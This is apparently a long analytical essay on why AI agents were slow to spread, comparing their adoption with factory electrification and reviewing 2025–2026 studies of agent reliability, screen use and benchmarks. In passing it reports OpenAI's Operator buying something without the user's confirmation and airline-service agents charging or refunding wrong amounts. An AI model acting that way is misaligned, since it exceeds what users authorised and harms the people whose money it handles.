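As long as growth is exponential, each of these corrections delays the date by a fixed amount. Comparing agents with a professional who is ten times as fast adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened the tasks GPT-5 could complete by a factor of 5.5, which adds another 10 or 17 months. With both corrections, an agent would complete an experienced developer's month of clean work 80% of the time by about June 2029, or early 2032 at the slower rate. Arguments that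 METR's tasks are easy therefore support a delay of a few years, unless there is also evidence that the gap between clean and messy work is growing, which a delay of several decades would require.

OpenAI and Google have published how often agents succeed at real research tasks inside the two companies. From these data, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Converting index scores into METR horizons would predict a horizon 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The OpenAI gap is only about five doublings, but Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

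Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those two points for each month raises the 50% horizon from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That is a doubling every five months, not far behind METR's pace. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam is right about reliable work and that the gains in what agents can sometimes do are real.

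These rates may also understate the improvement. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models got better. If staff started giving them harder tasks, the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

### Could the gains of 2025 be repeated?

Every date above depends on the doublings continuing. Late in 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that they had come from sources the companies couldn't use again at the same scale. Wiblin (2026) retells his two-part argument in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

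Reasoning models improved partly because they reasoned better, but more than two-thirds of the improvement seems to have come from developers letting them think for much longer on each question. Developers could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give models ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. Longer tasks on METR's chart also came with exponentially higher costs. In some cases an agent cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer.

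Ord also argues that reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, it learns something from every word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, often hundreds of pages long, and learns only whether the answer was right, not which step was wrong. Ord estimated that this might be as little as one-millionth as efficient as pre-training. Companies could expand reinforcement learning cheaply while they were doing very little of it, but another thousandfold increase would need more chips than exist.

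*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some support to the point about thinking time. It tested models that had to answer without writing out any working. On 43 benchmarks, models like GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the frontier horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizon, with thinking and tools allowed, doubles two or three times as fast. The tasks differ, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much thinking time contributes. Using long thinking time well is also an ability in itself, since a model that loses track of its reasoning gains little from more time.

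By July 2026 Wiblin had concluded that longer thinking mattered less than people had believed. His reading list includes a reply by Anders Cairns Woodruff of the AI safety group Redwood Research, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*. Woodruff found that the cost of running an agent had stayed near 3% of what a person would cost for the same work. Costs per task rose, but the tasks got longer, and people also cost more for longer tasks. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a five-hour task costs $500 by hand and about $15 with an agent, and a 167-hour task costs $16,700 by hand and about $500 with an agent. The agent costs 33 times as much for the longer task, but still about 3% of what the engineer would cost.

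Woodruff's ratio is good evidence against the claim that agents were becoming too expensive to use. If an agent costs 3% as much as a person, its price could rise thirtyfold before the person was cheaper, although a few runs could still be as expensive as Ord's examples. The ratio doesn't show whether there are enough chips to keep expanding thinking time and training, because even if agents are cheap, chips can run short when millions of people want one.

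The 2026 results count against the prediction that progress would slow that year. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview continued METR's fast trend until METR ran out of tasks, and OpenAI's version of the index kept rising at least as fast as the rate Epoch estimated for the period since late 2024. Ord may still have been right that gains from longer thinking time were running out. In January, Wiblin doubted that this would slow overall progress, because companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method gave diminishing returns. If Mythos was a much larger model, Anthropic found more to scale up by returning to the oldest method, pre-training.

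Ord's account of reinforcement learning has held up better. In early 2025, many people in the industry hoped that training on maths and code would also make models good at work that is harder to check, such as organising an event. This mostly didn't happen. Wiblin attributes the later success of agents such as Claude Code to training specifically on the tasks they do. If so, the coding trend will carry over to other jobs only as fast as developers can create practice tasks for them with results a program can check.

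## How long do useful technologies take to spread?

Patel read the low use of agents in 2025 as a sign that they weren't good enough. An older explanation is that firms are often slow to use technologies that plainly work. The standard example is the electric motor, which took about 35 years to go from its first use in a factory to supplying half the power for American factory machinery.

### The electric motor

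Before electricity, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this engine or wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, while leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

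Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Manufacturers went on to use them in three ways:

- **Line-shaft drive:** The owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.
- **Group drive:** From the 1890s, some owners gave each group of related machines its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could run while the others stood still.
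- **Unit drive:** Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. This became common only in the 1920s.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. The large gains came with unit drive, which let owners place machines in the order the work required and run overhead cranes where shafts had been in the way. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers with good results were probably keener to report them, but even half that gain would have been much larger than the saving on coal.

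Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow start largely to the factories that already existed. Owners would lose money by scrapping buildings and shafts that still worked, and the best layouts for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, needed a new single-storey building. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, as large power stations began to serve whole regions.

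In the 1920s, firms invested heavily in new plants and reorganised jobs as they rebuilt. Hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Factories faced other obstacles besides old buildings. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified gained a lot, but many others didn't electrify, and the paper points to a lack of finance and infrastructure. The motors would have worked, so this was purely deployment friction.

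Later adopters moved faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan, using borrowed technology, had electrified further than the United States by 1930. David and Wright explain that a follower can skip the pioneer's mistakes. Part of the American delay was therefore time spent learning what motors were good for, and later adopters did not have to repeat that learning.

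### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. Factories took another two decades to get half their power from electric motors, so it was too early to be disappointed with the microprocessor.

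Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modeled this in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A technology with many uses pays off only after firms also invest in new processes, products, business models and skills. National accounts mostly miss these investments because nobody sells them. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they collect the benefits. Plotted over time, the measure dips and then rises like a J.

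Suppose that 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend one year redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 90 with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 work in production and make 110 units, and measured productivity jumps by 22%. If the statistics had counted the redesign as output worth 10 units, they would have shown no change and then a rise of 10%.

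The correction can be large and slow to fade. In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after correcting for investments of this kind, American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Between those dates, the official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, decades after offices began buying computers. The researchers found that AI's effect was small then, but growing.

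The J-curve might explain why the share of firms reporting a profit from AI stayed flat in McKinsey's 2026 survey while large firms were scaling more agents. Companies usually book the cost of reorganising as an ordinary expense, so it lowers profit before any gains appear. But a technology that never becomes profitable also begins with spending and no visible return, so the dip doesn't show that profits will rise later. The J-curve also doesn't explain why most ChatGPT Agent users stopped using it, since it came with a subscription they already paid for and needed no investment from them.

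### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity and the internet, with economic effects that take decades to become transformative. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their paper of that name, separates the creation of a technology from its use. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates the stages with law:

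1. **Invention:** A developer creates a new language model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that further progress needs feedback from real use, because firms keep much of what they know secret and never write down much of the rest.
2. **Application** (they call it innovation): A company builds a legal research tool on the model. The limit here is reliability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but an exam mostly rewards recalling facts, which is what language models do best.
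3. **Adoption:** Lawyers and their firms start using the tool. People need time to learn it, and cautious firms wait until others have built up a track record.
4. **Diffusion:** Firms change their procedures and staffing around the tool, while courts and regulators change their rules. Institutions do this slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

Each stage also depends on the ones after it. In *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the paper for Second Thoughts, Steve Newman compares Google DeepMind's AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess within three hours by playing against itself. Waymo's cars had been in development for about 20 years by 2025 and were still not available on freeways or in snow, because the company had to learn from careful trials on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess. In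 medicine, they cite a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

They also dispute that generative AI spread unusually fast. About 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But a computer was expensive, and most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report* that AI has spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million weekly users. Both claims can be true, because a technology can gain users quickly even if most of them use it little.

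The argument has weak points. The paper called AI's effect on real software engineering apparently "modest" in the spring of 2025, and within a year coding agents had changed how many programmers work. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend some of the slowness they expect. Newman points out that they want governments and firms to keep people in control of AI systems, but governments and firms may not do so. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, but it gives no reason to expect AI to spread quickly.

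### Why a firm might wait on purpose

Owners of old factories waited because they had already paid for shafts, while a firm considering an agent may wait because it expects a better one. To use an agent properly, the firm has to connect it to its data and software, rewrite procedures and train staff, and may have to redo some of this for the next model.

Suppose this integration costs 100. Today's agent is worth 60 a year and next year's will be worth 140. Over two years, without discounting, the choices come out as follows:

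| Choice | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep today's agent | 60 + 60 − 100 | 20 |
| Adopt now and rebuild next year | 60 − 100 + 140 − 100 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then adopt | 140 − 100 | 40 |
| Adopt now and reuse half the integration next year | 60 − 100 + 140 − 50 | 50 |

Without reuse, the firm does best by waiting because agents are improving rapidly, even though today's agent would pay for itself. If next year's agent were no better than today's, adopting now would still gain 20 and waiting would lose 40.

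A firm does better to adopt now and rebuild later than to wait if a year of work from today's agent is worth more than the integration work the firm would have to repeat. In the example, it should adopt now if it can reuse more than 40% of its integration work. This also limits how much slow adoption deliberate waiting can explain. An agent that did a $100,000 job would repay $30,000 of repeated integration in under four months, so waiting a year for a better one would make little sense. Waiting is reasonable for moderately useful agents, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection about AI that really matches a worker.

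*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) works out a more general version in which a firm can deploy an agent now, run a limited pilot, or wait. The key quantity is the share of later improvement that an installed system picks up without new integration spending, which is different from the share of integration a firm can reuse. In the example above, deploying now would beat waiting if the installed agent picked up more than a quarter of the improvement without that spending.

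Tewari shows that faster expected progress favours waiting over deploying when

k × p > ρ × (k + d)

Here k is the firm's present skill at using AI, p is the chance that deploying later will be worthwhile, ρ is the share of improvement the installed system picks up, and d is the skill the firm would gain by deploying now. With Tewari's illustrative values of 0.8 for k and 0.2 for both d and ρ, faster progress adds more to the value of waiting than to the value of deploying now if p is above 25%.

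In the numerical version, today's AI has a value of 1. If the firm expects next year's AI to reach 1.8 and ρ is 0.2, deploying now is worth −0.10, waiting is worth 0.01 and running a pilot is worth 0.12. If it expects 2.4, the value of deploying now rises only to 0.02, while waiting rises to 0.16 and the pilot to 0.73. Pilots have such high values because Tewari assumes that the firm learns a lot from them at little cost. When ρ is 0.8 or 0.9, deploying now is the best option whether the firm expects 1.8 or 2.4.

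So a firm with many pilots and no large deployment may be acting sensibly or failing to commit, and Tewari notes that you can't tell which from its deployment status. Competition shortens the wait, since a firm that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. The paper is theoretical and uses made-up numbers, and its author works at a firm that invests in AI. It shows that waiting can be rational, but not how many firms waited for this reason in 2025.

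### Is AI like electricity?

The biggest difference is that agents run on computers firms already own and need no new factories, which removes the main cause of delay that David and Wright identify. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that integration takes time even when everyone has instant access to the tools. That is fair, but reorganising an office should still take less time than waiting for a building to wear out. AI's closest equivalent to a power station is a data centre, which takes a year or two to build.

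AI may also help to install itself. Unlike a motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, a capable agent could read a firm's procedures and write the code that connects it to an old database. Newman raises this possibility on behalf of people who expect fast change, along with the idea that nimble startups will outcompete firms that hold back. Unit drive similarly spread mainly through new plants. But an agent too weak to do a job is probably also too weak to install itself, so this help would arrive only as agents improve, and the agents of 2025 could take longer to spread than their successors. As Narayanan puts it, "Adoption happens at human speed," so legal approval and staff training would still take time.

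Coding is the best modern test. Code-completion tools went on general sale in 2022, and Claude Code and Codex followed in 2025. McKinsey's 2026 survey found substantial use, but not by most firms. Reaching that level took one to four years, depending on which release one counts from. Coding is an easy case because programmers can install their own tools and easily undo a bad change, so its lag is probably close to the shortest to expect. Electrification's lag is probably close to the longest.

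### From first ability to wide use

Suppose that an agent able to do most of an office job first exists in 2029. If it spreads as coding tools did, many firms would be using it between 2030 and 2033. Amodei's lag of one to five years between ability and revenue would put the revenue between 2030 and 2034. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the economic transformation around the middle of the century at the earliest. If the agent spreads as the electric motor did, it would take until about 2064 to be doing half of the work it is able to do.

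The 69 years between the two median dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers shouldn't count as an estimate of deployment lag. Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

All these lags start when the technology works, and we can't tell from history when agents will work. Someone who believes in lags of decades should expect low use in 2025 however good the agents were, so they should learn almost nothing about the agents' ability from it and can't cite it as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who believes in lags of a year or two can reasonably infer from low use that the agents of 2024 fell short, but this is weak evidence about the agents of 2027.

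Narayanan and Kapoor make one argument about when AI will gain the ability itself, as well as when its use will spread. If models can get good at law or medicine only by learning from real use, slow deployment will also slow the growth of ability, and both dates will move later. This is a claim about how AI systems learn, so the history of motors can't settle it. Coding is evidence against it so far, because developers could build practice tasks with checkable answers without waiting for most firms to adopt the agents.

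## What could general agents not yet do?

Accounts of why agents failed at assigned tasks in 2025 mostly cite four weaknesses in the agents themselves. They were unreliable over long tasks, they didn't get better at a job by doing it, their skill at code and mathematics carried over poorly to less clearly defined work, and they were bad at using on-screen interfaces. Legal approval and old databases can delay an agent's introduction, but they can't explain why it fails at a task it has already been given.

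### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing a task that needs n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish it 82% of the time.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99% cuts the error rate to a fifth, so it can attempt about five times as many steps, or 69, with the same chance of success. At 99.9%, the figure is 693 steps.

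This is how usefulness can jump while ability rises smoothly. Suppose the error rate starts at 5% and halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 88% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 94% | 73% |

Someone who will hand over a 100-step job only if the agent succeeds more than half the time won't use it until year 3, even though nothing special happens to the agent that year. Wiblin explains why coding agents took off in December 2025 in the same way.

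The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes one, but neither is true of real agents. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four errors out of five does as well as one that gets 99% of steps right. An agent may also get nearly every step right on some tasks and fail badly on others, so it succeeds on long tasks more often than its average error rate implies. For a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the formula gives a success rate of 0.1%. The curve fitted to METR's results for GPT-5 gives 13%, although METR had few tasks that long.

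Errors can also become more frequent as a task goes on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In one of them, web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history of other activity. The information they needed was still in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, but the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. So pⁿ explains fairly well why long tasks are hard, but it predicts a given agent's performance poorly.

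### Does an agent that worked yesterday work today?

An average success rate doesn't answer this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four measures of it from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with a reworded request, a broken tool or a changed data format.
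- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its chance of success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan also wrote the "normal technology" paper, so they came to the question already expecting AI to spread slowly.

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was.

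Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Their confidence moved closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it got no better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. On τ-bench, newer models broke fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

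This finding is easy to over-read because the team designed its measures to be independent of accuracy. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of them scores 0.36, so an agent can become more accurate and score lower. The measure is useful to an engineer who wants predictable behaviour, but it isn't evidence that agents fail as often as they used to. Most models also scored near the maximum for coping with faults and changed formats, which left the overall average less room to rise.

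A more practical measure is how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its November 2026 model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. By that figure, it got at least one of the five attempts wrong on more than a third of the questions. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must be between 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong, and 91%, if it is equally likely to make a mistake on any question.

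METR measured a similar gap in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon reached four hours a few months later, so the 80% horizon did not stay flat for long, at least on METR's clean tasks.

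### How firms worked around unreliable agents

Teams that put agents into use in 2025 mostly had them run only a few steps before a person stepped in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described agents in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent ran at most ten before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time, and the person at the end can catch many of the failures.

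The 20 interviewed teams were just as cautious. Sixteen had fixed the sequence of steps in advance, which makes their products closer to what Anthropic calls workflows than to what it calls agents. One team's agent wrote reports on software incidents but could not change the live system. Switching to a newer model could make a product worse because instructions tuned to the old model stopped working, and at least one team kept old models running for that reason.

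Reliability was the biggest problem these teams reported. When Pan and colleagues asked about priorities, 38% put technical performance (which includes reliability) first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts and leaves out teams that gave up before a pilot, so it probably understates the problem. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 138 conference talks from September 2024 to September 2025. Many teams expected rapid progress after a promising start but ran into instability. They then began with simple tasks and gave the agent more autonomy in stages. A language model did most of the reading for that study, and other models and two people checked its work.

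Unreliability matters much less when someone reviews the output. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it runs alone. Coding agents spread in settings where people reviewed their work. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Agent would do errands for users, so having to check its work defeated much of the purpose.

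### Why agents don't learn on the job

General agents lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, which Patel considers the main bottleneck. A new employee who is corrected usually soon stops making the mistake. A language model can't do this by itself, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. A correction affects the rest of that session and is then lost. Unless somebody changes the instructions, an agent will handle a firm's thousandth invoice no better than its first.

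Developers could keep training a model after release, but training on a narrow set of new examples can damage abilities the model already has. One model also serves millions of customers, so lessons drawn from one firm's files could leak to the others. Training a separate copy for each firm would prevent such leaks, but 14 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did no further training. Teams said that further training took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it for every new model.

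Developers use text instead. An agent can write notes to a memory file, for example that a customer pays in euros or that a test needs a particular command, and the harness puts them into the model's input next time. Longer contexts also let the agent read a firm's handbook and months of messages before it starts. Together, these methods cover a good part of what an employee learns in the first few weeks, such as names, rules and preferences.

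Written notes don't cover skills that nobody can put into words. Patel could give a model rules about the length of a podcast clip, but if he can't explain what makes one clip better than another, he can't write a rule for it. An agent that misjudges why it failed will also record the wrong lesson. Adding text has drawbacks too. Albayaydh and colleagues describe software agents that, late in long conversations, reread the same files, repeated commands that had already failed, and wrote redundant summaries that crowded out useful material.

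In January 2026 Wiblin judged that continual learning had made little visible progress during 2025, and that AI systems in a new job still "plateau really quickly". He listed this among the reasons timelines had lengthened. Poor continual learning limits coding agents less than most, because few other jobs leave as complete a written record as software, where the agent can read the code, its tests and the history of past changes.

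### From checkable tasks to messy ones

Most work lacks the quick automatic checks that make reinforcement learning effective for code. One of the agents Pan and colleagues studied handled health insurance approvals, and its developers learned of its mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

Reasoning mostly failed to spread beyond the tasks models were trained on, though people had decent reason to hope it would. Wiblin recounts that when developers had earlier trained models to follow instructions, the habit carried over to nearly everything users asked for. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that the failure with reasoning had lengthened his own timeline, because easy transfer had been one plausible way for progress to be unexpectedly fast, and he had now more or less ruled it out.

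In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show how agents still fell short at the end of 2025. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Weak models entered the wrong values into tools, for instance using "gold" as a customer's ID number when asked about gold-tier customers. Strong models rarely made that kind of mistake, but they failed to draw conclusions that a shop assistant would draw.

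In one task GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". A parent had asked for a refund because a child had used the parent's card, and said the package had arrived a few hours earlier. GPT-5 read the ticket and left it where it was, though an order that has already arrived can only be a return. Ritchie and colleagues work at Surge AI, which built the simulated shop for both training and testing. The company therefore benefits if people believe that such gaps exist and that training can close them, but the example is still hard to dismiss.

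Agents fail at some tasks partly because nothing checks their work. On TravelPlanner, a test of multi-day itineraries with many constraints, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding an outside program that verified each plan raised this to roughly 65%, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. Developers can build similar checks for other work if someone can define a good result, which takes experts and time. Professional work was still hard in November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best agent passed only 12% of the long tasks in a new test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and that every model scored zero in law, though safety filters lowered some of the scores.

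### Operating a screen

An agent that uses a computer receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then receives another screenshot, so it cannot see anything that happens in between. When Anthropic first released such an agent to the public in October 2024, it said that Claude had trouble scrolling and zooming, could miss brief notifications, and remained "slow and often error-prone", according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding*. The following summer, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes on a drop-down menu. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, once bought something without the user's confirmation, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

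Scores on short tasks have since risen a lot. The usual test is OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.4% and GPT-5.5 78.7%, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

That month XLANG Lab, which developed the test, published *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a much harder version with 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim, which requires reading the policy, matching receipts to bank records, finding an employee number in an old report, and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% with partial credit, which counts each correct part of the result. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but none of the models in the lab's breakdown by length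 completed a task over 163 minutes.

Agents dropped constraints the user had stated, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Their failures had little to do with clicking. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes, which they need to do to complete long chains of steps. Opus 4.8 also cost about $72 a task, or roughly $350 for each task it completed. That is far above the 3% of a person's cost that Woodruff found for METR's tasks, though $72 was the price with the model's thinking set to maximum.

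Reported scores for newer models on the same test are much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives 72.6% for that model at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* quotes Anthropic's figure of 81.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, without specifying whether it counts completed tasks or partial credit. Partial credit is more likely, because in June GPT-5.5 completed only 13% of tasks but scored 49.5% with partial credit, which is much closer to the next version's 65.7%. Researchers also don't all use the same tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results for 82 of the 108. The gain since June is probably large, but comparing 81.8% with 20.6% exaggerates it.

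*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on six kinds of system in November. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 68.5% of 300 tasks, and people on 77.3%. The best agents beat people on Linux, but the top score was 54.2% on Apple's desktop system and 41.7% on iPhones, 26 and 34 points below people. Someone who can use one kind of computer can usually use another, so this looks like the transfer problem again. One plausible reason is that developers can freely copy and reset Linux machines for agents to practice on, while Apple's systems need Apple hardware. The tasks take people about three minutes on average, so the near-parity overall doesn't extend to work like the expense claim.

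### Will more scaling be enough?

Many people at AI companies expect larger models and more training to overcome all of these limits without a new idea. They often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computing have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Alex Albert, who works there, wrote that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* recounts the company's claim that the model had become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. If that holds up, it is the kind of transfer that people found lacking in 2025. But it is the company's own account, and a model can have practised related skills without training on the exact task. Sutton himself doubts that language models are the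 right general method, and calls them a dead end in an interview on Wiblin's reading list.

Late 2025 produced evidence for both camps. Opus 4.5 and the coding agents of that December came from familiar methods, and they were good enough to make delegating long coding tasks worthwhile. So reliability, at least, could improve without a breakthrough. Wiblin also rejects the claim, then common among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a failure and progress had more or less stopped, and the measurements of 2026 support him. But if the coding agents worked because they were trained on that specific sort of coding task, as he thinks, their success is weak evidence that scaling will make agents reliable at work for which nobody has built practice tasks.

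The coding agents' results are not evidence about continual learning, since those agents didn't need it. Supporters of scaling can answer that a long enough context would make continual learning unnecessary, because a model that could read and use every correction from the past year wouldn't have to change its weights. That would require models to handle long inputs far better than the agents in Albayaydh's review did. If the supporters are right, an agent's second hundred tasks at a firm should also go better than its first hundred without retraining, which the firm could check. Most benchmarks can't test this. Shen and colleagues, for example, restore each machine to a clean state before every task, so an agent that learned on the job would score no higher than one that didn't.

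## Do agents succeed when the obstacles to using them are removed?

Researchers can remove the obstacles to using an agent to test whether it fails because it is hard to deploy or because it isn't capable enough. They give it the task, files, software and authority to act, so nobody has to get legal approval or connect an old database. If the agent still fails, the most likely cause is a lack of capability.

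This inference isn't certain. An agent can fail because researchers gave it poor tools or too little time, so a low score is closer to a minimum than to an exact measurement of its ability. A high score can overstate how useful the agent would be at a firm, because the people who build a test choose the task, write the instructions and gather the files, which someone at the firm would otherwise have to do.

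Researchers have tested agents with these obstacles removed, on work ranging from single documents to a working café. The agents mostly do worse as the work gets closer to a whole job.

### Single tasks with a clear brief

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work in 44 occupations across the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The model produces something like a report or a spreadsheet, and a grader compares it with a person's version.

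In September 2025 human graders preferred the best models' work to human work about 40% of the time, according to Wiblin. By July 2026 graders had an under 5% chance of preferring a person's answer to one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but these graders were AI models. OpenAI had warned that its own automated grader was "not a full substitute for industry expert graders". Wiblin still thinks the improvement is real, because the AI graders had preferred the human work less than a year earlier.

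Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test, the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Models get a command line and a web browser, and blind comparisons of their answers produce a rating on the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rating of 1932 for Fable 5, much higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. Because the tasks are public, developers could have trained models on them or on similar ones, which would raise the models' scores more than their ability.

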